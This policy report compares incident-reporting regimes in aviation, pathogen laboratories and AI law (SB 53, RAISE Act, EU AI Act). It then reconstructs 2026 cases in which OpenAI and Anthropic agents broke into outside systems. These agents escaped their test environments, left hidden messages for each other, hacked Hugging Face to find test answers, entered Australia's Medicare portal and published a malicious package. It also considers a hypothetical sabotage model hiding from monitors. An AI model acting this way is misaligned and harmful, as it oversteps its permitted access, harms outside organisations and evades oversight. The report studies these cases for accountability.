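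Reporting can decline in voluntary programs, as it has in others in aviation, so a program that protects reporters still has to keep persuading them to take part. A program for the US Air Force's transport and refueling crews received 688 reports in fiscal 2024 and was on track for 543 in 2025, a drop of about a fifth, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026). Reports to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, also fell. The foundation listed safer flying among the possible reasons but warned that participation might have dropped. AIN (2025), a business aviation news service, considered a drop in participation more likely because reports to NASA had stayed high, at about 11,000 a month.

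### Canada: a compulsory scheme with a good form

NASA's system is voluntary, so it is an imperfect model for a legal duty to report. Canada's laboratory scheme is compulsory and covers far more organisms than the American select agent rules, from moderate risk upward.

Under Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009), a worker who has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident must tell the licence holder "without delay", and the licence holder must then tell the government without delay. Nobody has to establish first that an exposure or a loss happened. The government can discard false alarms later, and investigators ruled out 31 of the 102 exposure reports in 2024.

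Canadian law also requires a laboratory to report accidentally producing an organism it has no licence to hold. The laboratory does not break the law by possessing the organism if it then disposes of it or transfers it properly. American rules have no equivalent category, which was one source of the confusion over the H5N1 shipment. In Canada, accidental possession or production accounted for between 64% and 86% of the non-exposure incidents reported each year from 2018 to 2022 (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). People evidently report this kind of event when the form has a place for it and the law does not treat them as offenders.

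Laboratories file through a website with separate forms for exposures, non-exposures and other events. Most questions are compulsory and offer a fixed set of answers, and government staff check each report for completeness. After an exposure, the laboratory must send a second report on the root causes and what it has done about them, so the first notice can be quick. The agency publishes an analysis every year, which laboratories get in return for reporting.

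In March 2018 the agency added questions to the exposure form with specific examples of "human factors", such as a manager who allows too little time to do a job safely. Human factors rose from 13% of all root causes cited in 2017 to 22% in 2018, and stayed between 20% and 28% through 2022. Balbontin and colleagues think the examples helped people recognize their own part in an incident. Because the change was sudden and lasted, this is some of the best evidence that a form's wording affects what people report, but it doesn't show whether more people filed reports.

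The evidence that Canada has increased reporting is weaker. The agency ran webinars, online courses and inspections to explain the duty to report, and Tran and colleagues say these "may have contributed" to more reports and shorter delays in 2024. The median delay between incident and report fell to five days, the shortest since 2020. But the exposure rate was only slightly above the average of earlier years, and the difference could be due to chance. The rate had doubled in 2018, but by 2022 it was below its starting point. If better forms and training had steadily improved reporting, the rate should not have fallen unless laboratories also became safer. The agency accepts that some incidents probably go unreported and that it cannot estimate how many.

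The five-day median also includes time before staff knew the organism was dangerous, because the agency counts from the date of the incident. A stricter deadline could shorten only the delay between that discovery and the report.

### Training: the medical evidence

In the dental survey in China, 90% of injured staff who had been trained to prevent needle-stick injuries reported their injuries, against 65% of those who had not. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the odds of reporting were about three times as high for trained staff. Staff whose employers tested them after the training were also more likely to report.

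Training may well have caused part of this difference. However, clinics that train their staff probably also have shorter forms and more sympathetic managers, and only about 46 of the injured workers were untrained. People who remember their training may also be more willing to tell a researcher they followed the rules. A trial that introduced training at some clinics before others would give much clearer evidence.

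Training is also a limited remedy because it helps only with the kinds of event it covers. The CDC team lead's course had not covered anything like the H5N1 shipment.

### The select agent hotlines

The Inspectors General's confidential hotlines for concerns about select agents have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, and only one in 2024.

That report went first to the Agriculture Department's Inspector General and then to APHIS's division of the Federal Select Agent Program. APHIS's division told the CDC's division, because both oversaw the institution, and the CDC's division referred the report to the health department's Inspector General. The Inspectors General ask the program to assess each report for rule violations, so a worker who calls the hotline may start an investigation of their own laboratory.

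The hotlines and NASA's system both promise confidentiality but otherwise have little in common. NASA cannot punish anyone, while the hotlines exist partly to find wrongdoing. NASA gives reporters a receipt that can protect them from a penalty. The hotlines offer no comparable waiver, so people have no reason to report their own mistakes there, and the hotlines are mainly useful for reporting somebody else. NASA also publishes what it learns, whereas the program's annual report includes little about hotline cases beyond how many there were and where they went.

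The raw numbers are only roughly comparable, because about 8,900 people have approval to work with select agents, far fewer than work in aviation. Workers can also take a concern to their own institution, so a small number of calls does not prove that many concerns go unheard. Still, the government can learn almost nothing about everyday mistakes from one report in a year from 230 institutions.

Reports to a NASA-style system would be harder to keep anonymous for laboratories than for aviation. Removing names protects a pilot because thousands of others fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only eight registered institutions can work at BSL-4, so even without names, a description of an accident with a rare virus could identify the laboratory and perhaps the person. A neutral recipient would have to publish such reports in groups or leave out details that other laboratories would find useful.

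### The argument over immunity and punishment

Critics of immunity object that it lets careless people escape the consequences of their mistakes. The FAA's terms address much of this concern by excluding deliberate violations, accidents, incompetence and any second violation within five years. The finding of a violation also stays on the record. Some people who deserve a suspension for a first careless mistake will still avoid one, but defenders consider the information from reports worth more than the suspensions.

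Many pilots probably file reports only to protect themselves, but those reports can still warn others about a confusing procedure. But they may describe events in the way that most flatters the pilot, and NASA has no means of checking them.

The most serious objection to anonymous reporting in pathogen laboratories is that a report without names is useless in an emergency. If a technician may have inhaled plague bacteria, doctors need to know who the technician is, and the regulator needs to know which laboratory to inspect. Aviation deals with this through two channels. The FAA's voluntary program does not replace any compulsory report, and accident reports are not anonymized. Laboratories could similarly report releases to the Federal Select Agent Program with full details, and near misses to a neutral body without names. At present, no national body receives reports of near misses with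 select agents.

The case for punishment is stronger than its critics usually allow. The largest recorded rise in select agent reporting followed the Texas A&M scandal, which ended with a heavy fine. Other laboratories had seen that failing to report could lead to such a fine and that outsiders could expose the failure through a records request, so both the probability of detection (p) and the sanction (S) had increased. The timing fits this explanation but proves little by itself, because laboratories may also have come to understand the definition of a release better in the same years.

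Opponents of punishment reply that it frightens people who made honest mistakes. The CDC team lead who delayed reporting the H5N1 incident had misread an unclear rule, and a fine for that would have taught colleagues to avoid attention. Worse, a worker who expects punishment for the accident itself has a reason to hide it, and a heavy penalty for silence may make someone who has already waited a week even less willing to come forward.

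The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different acts. Punishing honest accidents discourages people from reporting them, but people have more reason to report if deliberate concealment is punished. Canada's statute distinguishes between these acts. The government cannot use a worker's or licence holder's report against them in criminal proceedings unless they knowingly gave false information or showed "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's safety. The protection is modest, since it does not stop an employer from disciplining the worker or the government from changing the licence.

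Institutions need a similar distinction, because a promise to the technician does not reassure the university. The FAA forgoes enforcement when an organization finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it so that it will not recur, according to *AC 120-66C* (2020). Without the correction requirement, an airline could repeatedly disclose the same violation and avoid enforcement each time. The Federal Select Agent Program's corrective action plans are somewhat similar, but they follow from serious and recurrent problems and do not promise leniency to an institution that comes forward first.

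Even when reporters are immune from punishment, the people who depend on a laboratory will have a reason to discourage reports if every report of a torn glove closes it for a week. A regulator can reduce this disruption by stopping only the procedure that failed and by telling laboratories in advance which kinds of incident will lead to a closure.

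## Which AI incidents must developers report today?

California and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to report some incidents to a government office, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Illinois has a similar law. Congress has not passed a national requirement. The laws cover a narrow set of events that excludes most mishaps with a misaligned research model. If someone stole the weights of such a model, California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. The EU probably expects a report of the theft itself, if its law covers the model.

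### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The duty falls on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

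- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

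A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An AI agent that broke into a company's servers and did $5 million of damage would not meet this definition.

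A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of weights does not become one until someone is hurt. The rule therefore matters mainly when more people are in danger after the first injury, or when a model has deceived its developer. The select agent rules, by contrast, require immediate notice of a missing vial.

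The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* (2026) points out that Cal OES has no power under the act to demand a follow-up report or order a technical investigation.

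Lawmakers chose the harm requirement deliberately. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The bill was a compromise after Newsom vetoed a stricter one in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An injury is easier to establish than a danger, so the requirement makes the duty clearer and spares Cal OES many minor reports. But it fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim of keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", because it delays reporting until a risk has already injured someone.

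A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report. Only the state's Attorney General can seek this penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report these incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

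New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will send the reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm Davis Polk says the requirement applies to all frontier developers, not only the large ones. Reports must contain the same four items as in California. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to another law firm, Fisher Phillips.

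New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so the reportable events are probably much the same, and New York will mostly learn of them sooner. New York's new office can also issue regulations. The bill's sponsor says New York goes further than California by expanding access to incident reports and funding the office through fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

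*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes both the New York framework and the Illinois framework, Senate Bill 315, as inspired by California's. A weakness in California's definitions can therefore carry over into other states' laws.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models, which the act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's draft guidance on that duty does not apply to general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

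The act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that legislators wrote this list for AI systems built for a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. A model that hacks a company may do nothing on the list. "Property" in the act seems to mean physical objects, and a hack usually leaves the machines intact.

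The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that define serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. Its examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", the copying of weights out of a secure environment by an intruder or by the model itself. Similarly, Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, requires a report if a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to such a breach. The Code sets a deadline of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

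Neither document binds a court, and signing the Code is voluntary. But only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines. Herbosch finds the broader reading convincing because the duty exists to tell regulators about dangers that only the companies can see.

EU authorities began enforcing the act on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, far more than either state could impose for a single failure to report.

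| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Enforced since August 2, 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" |
| Events | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Probably the same | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment; in the Commission's reading, serious cybersecurity breaches |
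| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

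### Which research models the laws cover

Suppose a large California developer fine-tunes a copy of one of its frontier models to sabotage code while appearing helpful, to test whether its monitoring catches the sabotage. SB 53 treats the copy as a frontier model, because the 10^26-operation threshold includes the computing used to train the original.

Many other research models fall outside the law. If the same company built its saboteur from a small model, SB 53 would encourage but not require it to report an incident. A university or nonprofit that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not appear to be a frontier developer, since it has not used that much computing power itself, so the group that made the insecure-code model described earlier probably has no duty to report. The select agent rules, by contrast, apply to anyone who holds a listed organism.

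The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies to models that a provider has put on the EU market, and it is less certain whether it covers a model that stays inside the company. Some legal scholars argue that a model headed for the market must comply from the start of its development. That argument is a weak basis for covering research models, because nobody intends to sell them.

### If someone steals the weights

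If an intruder copies the saboteur model's weights and the company notices the next morning, SB 53 does not require the company to file an incident report, because the theft has not resulted in "death or bodily injury".

If the thief later used the model to cripple a hospital's computers and a patient died, the company would have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering that it had led to the death. But a thief has no reason to tell the company, and the hospital may not know which model the attacker used. If the thief instead used the model to steal $10 million, the company would still not have to report anything, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion.

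The same statute defines critical safety incidents more widely in its section on whistleblowers. There, a theft of weights counts if it results in property damage, and smaller models are covered too. But this definition only helps to determine which employees the law protects, namely those whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of such incidents. A protected employee could tell the Attorney General about a theft if they reasonably believed that it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee may therefore have the right to report a theft that the company doesn't have to report.

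New York's result is probably the same, with 72 hours in place of 15 days once someone has been hurt.

Of the three laws, the EU's is the most likely to require a report of the theft itself, since its guidelines give exfiltration of weights as an example and do not require injury. The company could object that it had never put the sabotaging model on the EU market. The AI Office could answer that the stolen file was an altered copy of a model the company did sell there. It is unclear who would win.

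### If a developer shares the model under the wrong label

An engineer means to send an outside testing firm the ordinary model but sends the sabotaging model instead. The testers treat it as a normal product, and some use it to write code for their own systems.

This mistake resembles the CDC's mislabeled H5N1 shipment, and the AI laws handle it about as badly as the select agent rules handled the shipment. SB 53 covers "unauthorized access" to weights, but here the company itself gave the testers access. Even if access to this particular model counted as unauthorized, the company would have to report the mistake only if it resulted in a death or injury.

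SB 53 does not count sending a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so the rules on releasing models do not apply either. If the engineer had instead posted the model on a public website, the company would have broken the law by not publishing a transparency report, which covers the model's intended uses, by the time of release. It would still have had no duty to tell Cal OES that a model trained to sabotage code was in circulation.

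The EU's text covers the mix-up no better. The mistake is hard to call a cybersecurity breach because nobody broke into anything, and the act's other categories all require serious consequences. If sabotaged code later disabled a power grid, the developer would probably have to report the incident, because the act includes consequences caused "directly or indirectly".

None of these provisions requires the company to warn the testing firm, which has the most urgent need to know. California's 24-hour notice goes to an authority. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 also doesn't let Cal OES pass incident reports to other developers.

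### If the model deceives its developers during an experiment

SB 53 was evidently written with this case in mind. If researchers test whether the saboteur will hide its work from a monitor, and it does, they have nothing to report because they are running "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The exemption is sensible because the experiment worked as intended.

The exemption is less clear if the model goes beyond the experiment, for example by also disabling the company's real security logs, which were not part of the test. It may cover everything the model does while researchers are testing it for deception, as the words "outside of the context of" suggest, or only the kind of deception they designed the test to produce, as "this behavior" suggests. The developer makes the first decision and has an obvious interest in the broader reading. For a model that exists only for deception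 research, that reading could exempt nearly everything it does.

The exemption doesn't apply if the evaluation was designed to test for something other than deception. For example, it wouldn't cover the deception if a model trained to write insecure code began hiding its actions from staff during a coding test. To be reportable, the deception would still have to show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the Institute for Law & AI says a developer cannot judge with confidence. Deciding against reporting is especially easy with a research model, because the developer can argue that the deception came from its own deliberate training and reveals nothing about its other models.

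The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", so a research model that fooled an outside tester would not meet the definition. A model that openly threatened people, as the insecure-code model did, would not meet it either, because an open threat is not deception.

EU law has no incident category for deception, so an experiment that stays inside the laboratory is probably not reportable. But the law doesn't exempt evaluations. Herbosch argues that weaker safeguards during a test do not remove the duty to report, since the act requires developers to test their models adversarially. If the saboteur deceived its handlers and then broke into another company's servers, the developer could not avoid reporting simply because the break-in happened during a test.

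### Changes that are not yet law

Newsom signed two further AI bills in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI models, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither appears to require incident reporting, though an auditor might come across an incident.

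On September 18, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. He asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The recommendations, published on November 18, would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing, and let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These changes would not bind companies unless the legislature acted.

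The Institute for Law & AI has suggested more precise wording. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed. The duty would cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, including small ones and those still in training. Developers would also have to report near misses that they consider important to public safety.

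These changes would cover the stolen saboteur, but they would cover the mislabeled one only if the company judged the mistake important enough. The proposal could also require too much reporting of deception. If companies had to report every circumvention of controls, and the exemption for evaluations disappeared, a company that studies misaligned models would have to report many successful experiments. The new text would need its own exemption, with a clearer boundary than the present one.

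In the summer of 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS, a financial news service. A separate proposal would contain only the reporting requirement, in the hope that Congress would pass it faster.

The White House accord that technology companies signed on September 29 is voluntary, so a company that did not disclose an incident would not break the law by ignoring the accord. California could give some federal standards more force. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or even a guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option would violate California law if it failed to meet the federal standard.

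### What is known about reports filed so far

Cal OES runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page that describes the portal, doesn't give the number of reports filed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them as they obtained accident reports from the National Institutes of Health. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals. So few developers are covered, and the reporting threshold is so high, that the first total could well be zero, which would be little evidence of how many incidents occurred.

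European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about hacking by AI models before disclosing it publicly in July, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which relayed a Reuters report. One official said the companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally", and the article calls the briefings voluntary, so they do not show that either company thought it was legally required to report.

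OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May 2026. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to the news outlet Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"). The headline implies a breach of the rules, but according to the article, the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Some of the packages the agents uploaded tried to steal users' credentials, which supports treating the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission's guidelines do not specify how much damage makes a breach serious.

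*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents by late November. A public decision on RubyGems would help other developers more than another general guideline, because it would show them what the Commission counts as a reportable incident.

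## How quickly did AI developers report the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers, mostly during tests. Once they understood what had happened, they told the victims the same day in one case, within three days in another and after about a month in a third. They took longer to notice the break-ins, from nine days to more than six months. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so California's law probably did not require the companies to report any of the break-ins. The timing therefore mostly reflects what companies do when reporting is voluntary.

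None of the models in the table below was a misaligned research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. Anthropic's models still had their safety training but ran without the filters that accompany its public products, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The record therefore cannot show how a developer would handle the theft of a model built to deceive, but it does show how two companies that also study misalignment notice an embarrassing event, report it to management and tell outsiders. Those habits would probably carry over to incidents with misaligned research models.

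| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Victim told | Public disclosure | Discovery lag | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 | September 24, by Australia's prime minister | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
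| Anthropic models break into three organizations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, July 24 | July 27, but one organization could not be reached | July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | By September 9 | September 9 | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days |

Discovery here means discovery by the developer, and the reporting lag ends with the developer's notice to the victim.

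### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data.

On July 19 an alert notified OpenAI's staff of unusual activity in the company's research network. They investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's network addresses in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and it told the public on July 21.

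The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. They ran code on its production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

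Accounts differ on who found the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. The technical report supports an account between these two. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, but its staff recognized the attack by comparing findings with a victim that had gone public four days earlier.

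### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI's reporting lag is zero only if July 20 counts as the day of discovery. OpenAI's own chronology includes several earlier dates on which staff saw part of the problem:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
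- On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI shut it down and told the maker of the software about the flaw the next day.
- On July 7, the hacking tests resumed, and on July 8 agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI took 55 days from May 26 to tell Hugging Face that its agents were escaping. Counting from May 26 is harsh, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face's systems. But that day they used other people's Hugging Face credentials, which someone had left exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

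According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages in early July, although one of the company's teams had seen such messages in May. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

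OpenAI's response to the July 5 discovery resembles the CDC's handling of its H5N1 mishap, which took 47 days to report partly because the event did not look like a "release". OpenAI's responders treated the discovery as a software flaw, fixed it, and promptly reported it to the company that could correct it. But the agents also had a habit of looking for ways out, which was not a software flaw and which no software company could have corrected.

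The June 27 decision matters most for misaligned research models. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test looks like it is doing its job. Staff would have this problem more often with a misaligned research model, and might mistake a real escape for part of the experiment.

### How much outsiders could check

OpenAI disclosed the details in stages over five weeks. In its first post, it described the attack and its models' role. On July 28 it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests, and that it was still notifying the owners. On August 5, at a security conference, it described the agents' secret message board. On August 26 it published the full chronology, including the warning signs.

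This order made sense for the victims, because Hugging Face needed to know quickly whose agents had broken in and could wait for the analysis. It was less useful to other developers. A developer that read only the July 21 post would not have learned that similar behavior had begun two months earlier. Knowing that might have prompted it to check its own older records for the same signs.

At OpenAI's invitation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI did not redact anything important to their conclusions.

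However, OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the May and June warnings and the response after July 19. Their 91 pages are good evidence of what the agents did but contain little about how quickly OpenAI noticed and reported it. OpenAI itself is the main source on that, just as the CDC was the main source on its own delays in 2014.

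### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The portal publishes totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

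Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on November 23. The break-in happened early on June 19, Australian time. A September report from KBIA, a US public radio station, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), gives the date as July 18, but the documents released later contradict this. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, and its security team had documented it by August 12.

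OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the message for nearly 36 hours.

The message described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used, and the agency mainly treated it as a flaw to verify. Agency staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the incident low in impact, took the portal offline and informed the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on September 19.

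The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to recognize the event and at least another 29 to send the email, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. A telephone call to a senior official might have avoided most of those nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained of an 84-day delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from June 18, the American date of the break-in, to the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

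Albanese made the incident public on September 24, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. According to Albanese, Altman admitted that OpenAI's protocols had not been good enough.

On September 16, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misaligned behavior by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare incident. According to Information Age, Australian officials understood that OpenAI would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting an outside party go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice as soon as possible.

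Delaying publication has a purpose, because publicizing a security flaw before the owner has fixed it would help attackers. The Australian agency's head of information security wrote on September 18 that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so both sides share responsibility for the two weeks between the email and the announcement. But the risk of helping attackers does not justify keeping the news from the owner, who cannot fix a flaw without knowing about it.

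Australia has since opened several inquiries. A task force led by the prime minister's department is reviewing whether the government's procedures suit AI incidents, and its findings will inform planned AI legislation. Another investigation is examining what the agent did. Albanese said officials would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the break-in themselves.

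### Anthropic's review of past tests

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had identified three incidents, which involved six of the runs. It notified the affected organizations on Monday, July 27, and published an account on July 30. Neither of the two organizations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

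The tests used fictional companies as targets, and the models were told they had no internet access. A misconfiguration at an outside testing firm gave them access anyway. In one incident, a model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

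Three days, including a weekend, is fast, but the earliest incidents dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since then. The company acknowledges that watching the logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic says it started looking because of what OpenAI had published, which makes its search the clearest example from 2026 of one organization's report helping another find its own incidents.

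Anthropic's July review missed a case, even though the company knew what it was looking for and had complete records of its test runs. On September 9 it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had notified everyone affected but gave few details, according to Reuters. Financial News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Case of 'AI Hacking External Systems'* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find the incident until August. By then the company had widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, and it found no further cases, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

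Anthropic considers the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had reason to think the targets were part of the exercise. This fits the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because that model came to recognize in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued the attack each time. The label could matter for reporting, because a company required to report only misaligned behavior would have some room to classify an incident like this as a configuration error.

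### Other cases, with fewer dates

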